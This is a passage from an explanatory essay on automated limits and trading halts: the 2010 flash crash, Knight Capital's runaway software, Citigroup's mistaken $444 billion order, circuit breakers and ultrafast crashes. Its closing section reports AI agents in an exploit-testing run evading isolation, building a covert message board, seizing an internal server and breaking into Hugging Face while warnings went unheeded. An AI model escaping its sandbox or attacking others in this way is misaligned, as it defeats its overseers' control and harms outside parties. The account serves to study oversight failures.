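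3. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. The buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.
4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
5. At 2:45:33, trading resumed. The price steadied and then rose, although the program carried on selling until 2:51.

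In the third stage, the fast traders made more than 130 trades for every contract they added to their holdings. A person watching trading volume would have seen an exceptionally active market just as the real buyers were leaving.

The pause came from stop logic, a feature that detects chains of stop-loss orders regardless of who is selling or why. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. IFM (2011), an educational foundation for the futures industry, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place.

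CME Group says the pause let buyers return and led to the rally. The timing supports this, as the price hit its low in the same second that the pause began. FIA also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal. However, we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause, and CME Group was defending its own software. A pause triggered by a steep fall will also often come near the bottom, whether or not it causes the recovery.

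The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the market was falling and 40,000 while it was rising again. Its limit hadn't changed, but buyers had come back. In the 23 minutes of recovery, investors who were building up holdings bought more than 110,000 contracts, over 12 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days.

### Shares that sold for a penny

Individual shares kept falling after the futures market had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their software to stop trading when prices moved sharply. The pause gave their staff time to check whether the price data were wrong, how much risk the firm had taken on, and whether exchanges were likely to cancel trades later. Some firms resumed trading, while others offered worse prices, traded less or withdrew altogether.

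Each firm had a sensible limit that protected it, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers. The effect on prices is similar when fifty programs all sell within their separate caps, although in that case the programs keep trading instead of pausing.

Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes". Market makers had to keep offering to buy and sell, so when they didn't want to trade they offered absurd prices, such as one cent or $100,000. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, briefly sold for a cent. The exchanges had a rule that halted all share trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10 per cent, but it didn't apply after 2:30 p.m., and the Dow's worst fall that day was about 9 per cent.

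About 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands at prices within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 different shares and funds, were at least 60 per cent above or below that price. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel those trades.

They chose the figure of 60 per cent that evening. If a share stood at $50 at 2:40, an investor who sold it for $19 got it back, while one who sold for $21 had to accept the loss. Cancelling trades can reverse some of the harm, but traders who don't know the rule beforehand can't tell which of their trades will stand. A firm that bought at $19 and sold other shares against that purchase could have the purchase cancelled and be left with only the sale. CME Group therefore asked for a standard cancellation rule, known in advance, and an end to stub quotes.

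### What machines did and what people decided

Computers carried out the sale, traded contracts back and forth, paused the futures market and matched orders with one-cent quotes. People had made most of the decisions behind those actions, some well before that afternoon. Someone at the fund manager chose to sell 75,000 contracts with a single program, set the 9 per cent target and set no condition on price. Staff at other firms decided how far prices had to move before their software stopped trading, and later whether to restart it.

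Thirteen minutes passed between the start of the sale and the lowest price. That is long compared with anything in air defence, and should have been enough time for somebody at the fund manager to pause the program. The joint report doesn't establish whether anyone considered pausing it. A condition such as "stop if the price falls by 3 per cent" would have needed no supervisor and would probably have stopped the program by about 2:44. By then the program had already made most of the sales that came before the low, so the condition might only have made the final fall smaller.

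### The argument over the cause

Reporters soon identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported the firm as saying that its trades made up only about 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed such sales easily. CME Group made a similar defence and added that the firm made less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

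These percentages are less reassuring than they sound. A program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume accounts for less than 9 per cent of current sales when volume is growing. If volume doubles every minute, its share is only 4.5 per cent, even though it sells twice as much each minute. Counting every resale in the total volume also makes any seller who doesn't buy back look smaller.

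Net sales are a better measure because they leave out contracts that a trader quickly bought and resold. According to the joint report, investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low, while those building up holdings bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts, more than the gap of about 30,000, so there would have been enough buyers without it if everyone else had behaved the same. But others might have behaved differently, and the other 45,000 contracts came from other sellers.

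Economists with access to records of every trading account also examined the high-frequency firms. Sixteen accounts made almost a third of the day's E-mini trades but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a gap of 30,000. The economists concluded that these firms didn't cause the crash but worsened it by selling to the few remaining buyers before slower traders could.

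In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. On 6 May 2010 his software kept sell orders worth around $170 million to $200 million in the E-mini market and changed them more than 19,000 times. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

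Sarao's plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash. According to the authorities' own account, he switched off the program that placed these orders at about 2:40, five minutes before the low, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. His orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had written when the joint report came out that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), and the spoofing case is compatible with that view. The five-second pause worked without anyone first having to determine what caused the crash.

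### The limit that Knight Capital had disabled

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because its programmers had accidentally disabled a limit seven years earlier. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the events in detail.

Knight used software called SMARS to split a customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg could still stop.

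In July 2012 Knight installed new software so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new software reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the software to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one, and no second technician checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal that it had finished.

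Knight had received 212 customer orders that triggered the fault. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. The trades left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

A cap on net exposure can miss a failure like Knight's. Subtracting what Knight owed from what it owned gives a net exposure of $350 million, but its gross exposure was $6.65 billion. A $400 million cap on net exposure would have allowed the whole episode, whereas a $100 million cap on gross exposure would have stopped it after about 40 seconds, assuming exposure grew at its average rate.

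### Ninety-seven e-mails and a harmful repair

Knight had already set a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. At $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, the position grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so an enforced cap would have been reached in under a second. But Knight hadn't connected the cap to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect. (One of the firm's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much, which shows that Knight knew how to build one.)

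Knight relied on people to watch its main risk screen. The screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind and became inaccurate during heavy trading. Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, but the account held shares from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from.

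An earlier warning had given staff almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 and losses could begin. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's computers sent 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the employees who received them generally didn't read them.

Once the losses began, technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. Under severe pressure to intervene, they wrongly suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. That exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers too, so more customer orders set off the same fault.

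Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. It would also have been costly, since SMARS handled about 1 per cent of all US trading in listed shares, and Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect it despite that cost. With an automatic limit, Knight would have decided beforehand when to stop trading.

The SEC concluded that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the regulator brought under that rule, according to SEC (2013). In its reviews, Knight had mainly checked whether its existing controls worked, and had never considered what would happen if SMARS went wrong. In 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had fixed that problem without looking for similar ones.

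The regulator had the benefit of hindsight when it claimed that a simple double-check could have averted the whole event. A second technician might also have overlooked the eighth server. The case for an enforced cap on total exposure is stronger because a cap doesn't depend on anyone finding the fault. But someone would still have had to set it high enough for Knight's normal business.

### Citigroup's extra $444 billion

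On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software prepared an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets, describes what happened to the order almost minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024).

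The trader did check the total. The program should have multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the program used −1 instead. The screen showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

Citigroup's software then showed a window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* says that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft warnings, which a trader can override. The trader could have cancelled everything, but overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

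Reading the whole list would have meant going through 40 screens of 18 lines, much like the stream of permission prompts that coding agents produce. The next window was much easier to understand. It showed a request for final confirmation and the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The trader clicked "OK" despite having the information, the time and the power to stop the order, so a shorter list of warnings might not have been enough.

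One soft warning had a limit of $100 million for the value of the entire basket. It appeared in the list but didn't show how large the order was, because price data was missing. Issuing a warning when data was missing was sensible. Substituting a price of −1 was much worse, because it gave the trader a false reason to carry on.

### What stopped most of the order

Most of the $444 billion never reached an exchange:

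| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Original mistaken order | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual shares | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Still free to sell without a suspension | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

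The hard blocks rejected any order for a single company's shares above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders but let 291 smaller ones through. Since 291 orders of just under $2 billion each could total about $580 billion, the blocks gave almost no protection against a mistaken basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA says one would have rejected the entire order.

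The New York block was set at $4 billion, 69 times the sale the trader intended. A smaller error of $3 billion would have passed it and could still have done considerable damage. A cap for the whole desk has to allow for its largest legitimate order, so it can't catch every mistake in a small order. A sale of $58 million would need its own limit, perhaps based on the customer's request.

Citigroup had also chosen a method that sold the shares gradually through the day to get a price close to the day's average. This also limited the rate of sale. At about $100 million a minute, the software passed the intended total in roughly 35 seconds, but nearly all of the order was still unsold when the trader found the error.

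Another control suspended sales of a company's shares if their price moved too far from its level when the order began. Citigroup had set the limit at 5 per cent, then raised it to 15 per cent in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices volatile. More than two years later, nobody had reviewed the new limit. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA says the old limit would have suspended more.

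The people assigned to monitor the trades did worse than the software. Because of staff leave, the team responsible for the trader's orders had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the mistake. The software generated 284 alerts about the size of the orders within six seconds of their arrival, but the replacement team passed none of them on. When share prices fell, its members telephoned other desks and searched the news for an explanation, unaware that Citigroup was selling. A second monitoring team, whose software hid all but eight of the alerts, sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

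The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, on a different screen that showed Citigroup's overall position. The position should have been about $1 billion in one direction, but it was $800 million in the other and growing. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after selling began. By then, a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 per cent.

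Citigroup lost $48 million. The two British regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a $4 billion block on baskets in London, cut the limit for individual shares from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent.

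### Which limits held

Citigroup's hard blocks and the pause in the futures market worked even though their designers had probably never imagined what would trigger them. The $2 billion block stopped the order because of its size, so nobody had to predict that a missing price would become −1. This is the best evidence in these cases for setting limits in advance.

The 9 per cent limit on E-mini sales failed because the program could raise the volume it was measured against. A limit based on past volume can still be useful, because a new order can't immediately inflate that figure. Citigroup had a hard block at 95 per cent of a share's average daily volume for orders that went directly to exchanges. The mistaken basket took another route, but the FCA says the block would have cancelled the whole basket if it had applied. The E-mini program could similarly have used average volume for that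 time of day. It would then have sold more slowly, although the fund manager would have had to wait longer for its hedge.

Other limits were missing or were not enforced. The E-mini program had no condition on price, and Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value. Knight had a $2 million cap for the right account, but the cap was not connected to its orders. An auditor who only read Knight's list of limits might have been reassured, but a test order above the cap would have exposed the problem.

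Citigroup's price control shows how a working limit can gradually become less effective. Raising the limit in March 2020 was reasonable, because the old setting would have stopped many legitimate trades in a volatile market. The mistake was letting the emergency setting become permanent. A temporary change could expire automatically after a month unless somebody renewed it, so the stricter limit would return if nobody acted.

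These cases can't show how often limits work, because regulators investigate the orders that reach the market and cause trouble, while a mistaken order that a hard block rejects usually leaves only an entry in a company's records. Brokers could help by publishing how many orders their limits reject and how many of those were errors. The second number matters because a very low limit would catch almost every mistake but also block so much ordinary business that traders would ask to override it.

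## Do automatic halts give people time to act?

An automatic halt stops everyone from trading, unlike Citigroup's hard blocks, which rejected part of a mistaken order while everyone else went on trading. Software detects that prices have moved too far and suspends trading within about a second, and people then have some minutes to work out what is happening. Didier Sornette's *Critical Market Crashes* gives the usual argument for halts, that brokers can use the time to reach their clients and get new instructions or more collateral. The five-second pause of 2010 was too short for that, but US exchanges' halts now last five or 15 minutes.

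### Stopping the whole market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent. US exchanges responded the next year with the first market-wide circuit breakers, which stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Those were falls of 12 and 19 per cent at the time, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and the brokers' regulator wrote with advisers from banks and trading firms.

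A trigger set in points becomes a smaller percentage of the index as share prices rise. The exchanges had raised the first trigger to 350 points by the time it tripped on 27 October 1997, but that was only 4.54 per cent of the Dow. Trading resumed after half an hour, and within 24 minutes the index had fallen another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the triggers were far too low, since the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10 per cent. That was too high to halt trading in the crash of May 2010, so they lowered it in 2012.

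The SEC's investor guide, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, gives the three levels now in force, which the exchanges measure as falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13 per cent | The same again |
| 20 per cent | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

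The system that distributes share prices receives a new value of the S&P 500 every second from 9:30 a.m. If the index is down 7 per cent, the system alerts the exchanges, which halt trading in every share. After 15 minutes, the exchange that lists each share holds an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. Normal trading then resumes.

A fixed timer therefore determines when trading resumes. People decide whether to enter, change or cancel their orders, and those orders determine the price at which each share reopens. This is less control than "time to act" suggests, but an investor who knows that she can sell in 15 minutes has less reason to panic than one who doesn't know whether she can sell this week. After the 1987 crash, officials in Hong Kong kept the exchange shut for the rest of the week, and its main index fell by a third on the day it reopened.

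### Price bands around each share

A market-wide halt does nothing for a single share that collapses while the rest of the market holds up. The SEC approved a second system for this on 31 May 2012, in response to the crash of 2010, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*. (FINRA is the brokers' regulator.) A fact sheet from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) explains how "limit up-limit down" works:

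1. Software calculates a reference price for each share, usually the average of its trades over the past five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that price, and nobody may trade outside the band. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either side, so a $25 share can trade between $23.75 and $26.25, as in an example on the LULD Plan's website.
3. If sellers will accept $23.75 and nobody is buying, the share enters a "limit state". Trading carries on if buyers take all those offers, or the sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds.
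4. If neither happens, the home exchange pauses the share for five minutes. It can extend the pause by another five.

According to a 2013 Federal Register notice, the bands are meant to prevent mistaken trades and trades made during a momentary shortage of buyers, while the pauses allow for price moves that have a real cause. If a company announces that its main product doesn't work, its shares may be worth half what they were a minute earlier. With only a band, sellers would be stuck at $23.75 with no buyers.

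### When the pauses made prices worse

Before the New York market opened on Monday 24 August 2015, the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 was more than 5 per cent below Friday's close. E-mini futures had fallen to the lowest price their exchange allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The index didn't fall far enough to halt trading across the whole market, but the price bands on individual securities triggered 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that an SEC commissioner cited an estimate that more than 1,000 of the pauses, about 85 per cent, were in exchange-traded funds.

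An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share itself. Arbitrage normally keeps its price close to the value of the basket. If the basket is worth $100 and the fund sells for $99, a large trader can buy the fund, swap it for the shares inside and sell those for a profit of about a dollar. This buying pushes the fund's price back up. The trader has to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them.

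On 24 August 2015, safeguards meant to prevent a disorderly fall kept nearly half of the securities in the exchange-traded funds from trading when the NYSE opened. Traders who couldn't price the funds' holdings stopped buying the funds. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) adds that these traders feared exchanges would later cancel some trades, as happened in 2010. BlackRock sells exchange-traded funds, so it had reason to blame the market's rules. One of its funds, which follows the S&P 500, briefly fell 26 per cent while the index was down only about 5 per cent.

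The bands could also delay the recovery. Suppose a fund whose basket is worth $100 reopens at $80. With a band of 5 per cent around $80, nobody may pay more than $84 until the reference price rises, and a rush of buyers can set off another pause before the price returns to $100.

Delayed openings on the NYSE can't fully explain the violent swings, because a fund that holds only Nasdaq shares had them too. The funds traded normally again after the first hour. Still, this is the clearest case of halts doing harm. Each pause was reasonable for the security concerned, but a fund's value depends on shares that may pause or open at different times from the fund itself.

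### China's four days

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers at the start of 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 5 per cent by early afternoon. Trading resumed after the halt, and about six minutes later the fall reached 7 per cent. On 7 January it reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour all day. The regulator suspended the circuit breakers that evening.

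China's two triggers were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. The American gap was three times as wide, but a price that moves at random typically takes nine times as long to cross it. Investors who came back after the first halt in China knew they might have only minutes before the market closed for the day.

The breakers probably made two bad days worse, but they can't explain the whole slump. Many people blamed them for the crash, and the regulator accepted that they had drawn prices down towards the trigger. But investors had other reasons to sell, as a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire and the currency was falling. Share prices also kept falling without the breakers, and the main Shanghai index lost more than 6 per cent on 26 January.

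### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide breakers tripped four times within ten days as the pandemic spread. The figures come from the MWCB Working Group:

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

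All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped in time. By comparison, staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, halted trading by hand. This took them about a minute each time, even though they were already on a conference call with the other exchanges, waiting for the announcement. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. A minute is quick for a person, but on 16 March the breaker tripped one second after the share market opened.

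Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, because quoted prices fluctuated less afterwards and the auctions attracted about as many orders as usual. The index still fell further after all four halts. The halts couldn't change how serious the pandemic was, and investors who thought shares were worth 10 per cent less were entitled to sell.

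The Working Group's advisers included several of the largest trading firms. It also compared the four days with calmer ones, when prices would have behaved differently anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* corrected for that difference with a comparison group, as economists did for Taiwan's switch to continuous trading. It found that prices were more volatile, and the gap between buying and selling prices wider, immediately after trading resumed. But the halts also increased trading, and in particular brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most, which is consistent with people having used the 15 minutes to look for bargains.

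People also needed practice. Trading firms told the Working Group that they were unsure during the first halt how each exchange would treat their waiting orders, but became more certain with experience. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, though that halt came in the middle of the day, when all the shares had already been trading. The Working Group recommended that the most important firms take part in at least one test a year.

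CME has since changed its rules so that share-index futures resume trading five minutes before shares do, which gives investors a price to look at before the auctions. Coordination is weaker at night. On three of the four days, E-mini futures had already fallen by their 5 per cent overnight limit before New York opened. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver complains that no coordinated rules apply outside normal hours, and wants the overnight limit replaced with a halt that allows trading to reopen.

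### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Investors' expectation of a trading halt may make the halt more likely, a possibility economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in the *Journal of Finance* in 1994. A fund manager who has to sell a large holding would normally spread the sale over the day to get a better price. If she thinks trading may stop, she sells more of it right away. When many investors do the same, their sales push the price towards the level that triggers a halt.

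*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later paper by Hui Chen and three colleagues, presents a model in which the problem comes from borrowed money. Optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. As the price nears the trigger, the optimists sell shares to reduce their borrowing, because they won't be able to sell during the halt, however bad the news. The pessimists then set the price. In the model, a breaker makes prices more volatile near the trigger and more likely to reach it.

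It is hard to tell whether prices fall faster because people react to an approaching halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7 per cent trigger. But a price that moves at random shows the same pattern if one looks back only at the days when it hit the trigger. On average, its distance from the trigger grows with the square root of the time before the hit. If the average distance was one point a minute before, it was two points four minutes before and four points 16 minutes before. The price took three minutes to cover the second-to-last point and one minute to cover the last, so the fall appears to speed up even though nobody reacted to the trigger.

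Better studies have had mixed results. David Cho and three colleagues found in 2003 that share prices in Taiwan sped up towards their daily upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of this for the lower limit. Henk Berkman and Onno Steenbeek had earlier compared futures on the same Japanese index in Osaka, which had tight price limits, and Singapore, which had looser ones. They found no such acceleration in Osaka. The comparison is useful because any news affected both markets equally. But these price limits could last all day, so they may affect traders differently from a 15-minute halt.

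The best evidence, though limited, suggests that the US breakers don't act as a magnet. The WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the halts of March 2020. The Working Group cited two days that month when the S&P 500 came close to the next trigger without reaching it, falling 6.07 per cent on 11 March and 12.18 per cent on 16 March. In 2016 an SEC advisory panel had suggested raising the first trigger from 7 to 10 per cent, partly because of what happened in China. After March 2020, the one person who served on both the panel and the Working Group no longer saw a need for the change.

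Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when traders had little time to rush to trade before the halt. Only on 18 March did prices fall for two hours beforehand, so a confident conclusion about whether traders rush would rest on a single afternoon. No US market has yet come close to the 20 per cent trigger, where traders would have the strongest reason to rush because the market would not reopen that day.

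### A crash with no common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many exchanges, and no circuit breaker covers them all. On 10 October 2025 Donald Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Within a day, crypto exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

These forced sales, called liquidations, are automatic. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the trader's $1,000, so the exchange's software sells the Bitcoin shortly before that point to protect the loan. The sale lowers the price, which triggers the liquidation of other traders' holdings. Each exchange's rule is sensible on its own, but together the rules produce a chain of sales like the stop-loss chains that the futures market's pause can interrupt.

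Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued customers' collateral at the exchange's own price, so it liquidated the positions of some customers who would have been safe at the wider market price. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation.

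A common halt across exchanges might have given customers time to add collateral, and Binance time to notice that its price was wrong, but lenders would have carried the risk of further falls during the pause. If one exchange had halted alone, its customers could have been worse off, because they would have been unable to trade while prices kept falling elsewhere. Nobody had the authority to order a common halt, so it's impossible to say how one would have worked.

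### Crashes that are over before a halt can begin

Some price moves end before a person could notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued that trading on timescales below about a second is a different kind of market, in which only machines take part. For an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520, or about 12 per trading day.

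For comparison, they cited evidence that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in trouble. The sizes of price moves lasting longer than about a second followed a different statistical pattern from those of shorter moves. The change began at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes.

Johnson and colleagues explained this with a model of crowding. Each trader sees whether the last *m* price changes were up or down, and chooses among about 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so 100 programs average about six per strategy. Programs that share a strategy buy or sell together. When 100 traders act independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 10 (the square root of 100), but when they move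 in crowds the imbalance grows in proportion to their number. Slower traders can use more information, so they have more strategies and crowd together less.

The pattern fits the data, but the data don't identify who traded. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules instead. They examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four volatile months and found that 67.85 per cent began with intermarket sweep orders. An ordinary order has to go to whichever exchange has the best price. A sweep order lets the sender trade at one exchange immediately if the sender also takes the best price at each of the others. The rule protects only the best price at each exchange, not the orders behind it.

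Suppose exchange A has buyers at $50.00, $49.50 and $49.00, and exchange B has buyers at $50.00 and $49.98. A seller in a hurry sells to both buyers at $50.00, then sells on A at $49.50 and $49.00. The price drops by 2 per cent although a buyer on B was still offering $49.98.

Johnson and colleagues doubted that a faulty rule was to blame, because spikes were as common as crashes and some rules restrict only falling prices. That argument doesn't rule out sweep orders, which can push prices up or down. The two explanations are also compatible, since a program may well have sent the sweep order.

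More recent data support an explanation based on thin markets. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded US shares a year and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines had 444 of the 2021 events on a single day, during a wave of speculative buying, but the number nearly doubled even without those. The events tended to happen when few orders were waiting, especially just after the market opened and after it closed. Cancelled orders leave gaps between the prices of the remaining orders, and the next order to buy or sell can make the price jump across a gap. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that it makes no difference whether a person or a program sends that order.

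No pause can give people time to intervene in these events, which lasted 413 milliseconds on average in the study by Golub and colleagues. The limit state that comes before a pause can last 15 seconds. The average price move was 2.45 per cent, well inside a 5 per cent band. The band can still cap the damage as a preset limit, because it automatically blocks a trade at one cent, but it doesn't give people any more time to act.

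### What a halt needs

A halt is useful only if stopping is safer than carrying on. A 15-minute halt in share trading is inconvenient, and can be a serious problem for an investor with debts, but the companies still exist and investors still own their shares. Other machines need continued attention after they stop. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. But the fuel kept producing heat, and all three melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling. Similarly, a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable unless its developer has planned how to undo the partial move.

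Where several machines affect one another, their halts also need a common trigger. In March 2020, a fall in one index halted trading in every US share at once. But in August 2015, trading in funds and in the shares they held stopped and restarted separately, and in October 2025 each crypto exchange followed its own rules.

The rule for restarting a system deserves as much thought as the trigger for halting it. When China's stock market reopened after a halt, a further drop of two percentage points was enough to close it for the day. In 2003, an order to take Patriot launchers off standby also caused a missile to launch.

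A crew cannot safely stop a missile defence system during an attack. Aegis has a switch that blocks launches, which is safe to use in peacetime or when friendly aircraft are landing. But if the crew uses it when a real missile is close, the missile can sink the ship.

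## Who acts when an automated monitor raises the alarm?

Stopping a software test should be far easier than switching off a ship's defences under attack, because the company loses some computing time and can start again the next day. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, after OpenAI had received three warnings about their behaviour in the previous seven weeks.

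The agents in the break-in were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives the sequence:

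| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Security software detects agents scanning the research network; responders investigate and advise that the run needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy use brings down an internal server; responders find that an intruder has had administrator control of it |
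| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and link the break-in to OpenAI's agents |

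### Two weeks' warning

Agents took administrator control of the server on the evening of 26 June, and OpenAI's software raised the first alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The alarm was accurate, and the responders had two weeks to act before the break-in, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most.

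They probably let the run continue because scans are expected in a hacking exercise. Once they knew the scans came from ExploitGym, the alarm seemed to have an innocent explanation.

On 5 July the responders took the server offline. They also withdrew the agents' access keys and then blocked the weaknesses they had found. They repaired the server but did not change the agents. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July an agent had reached a public website. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or its significance, although the responders of 27 June had found it.

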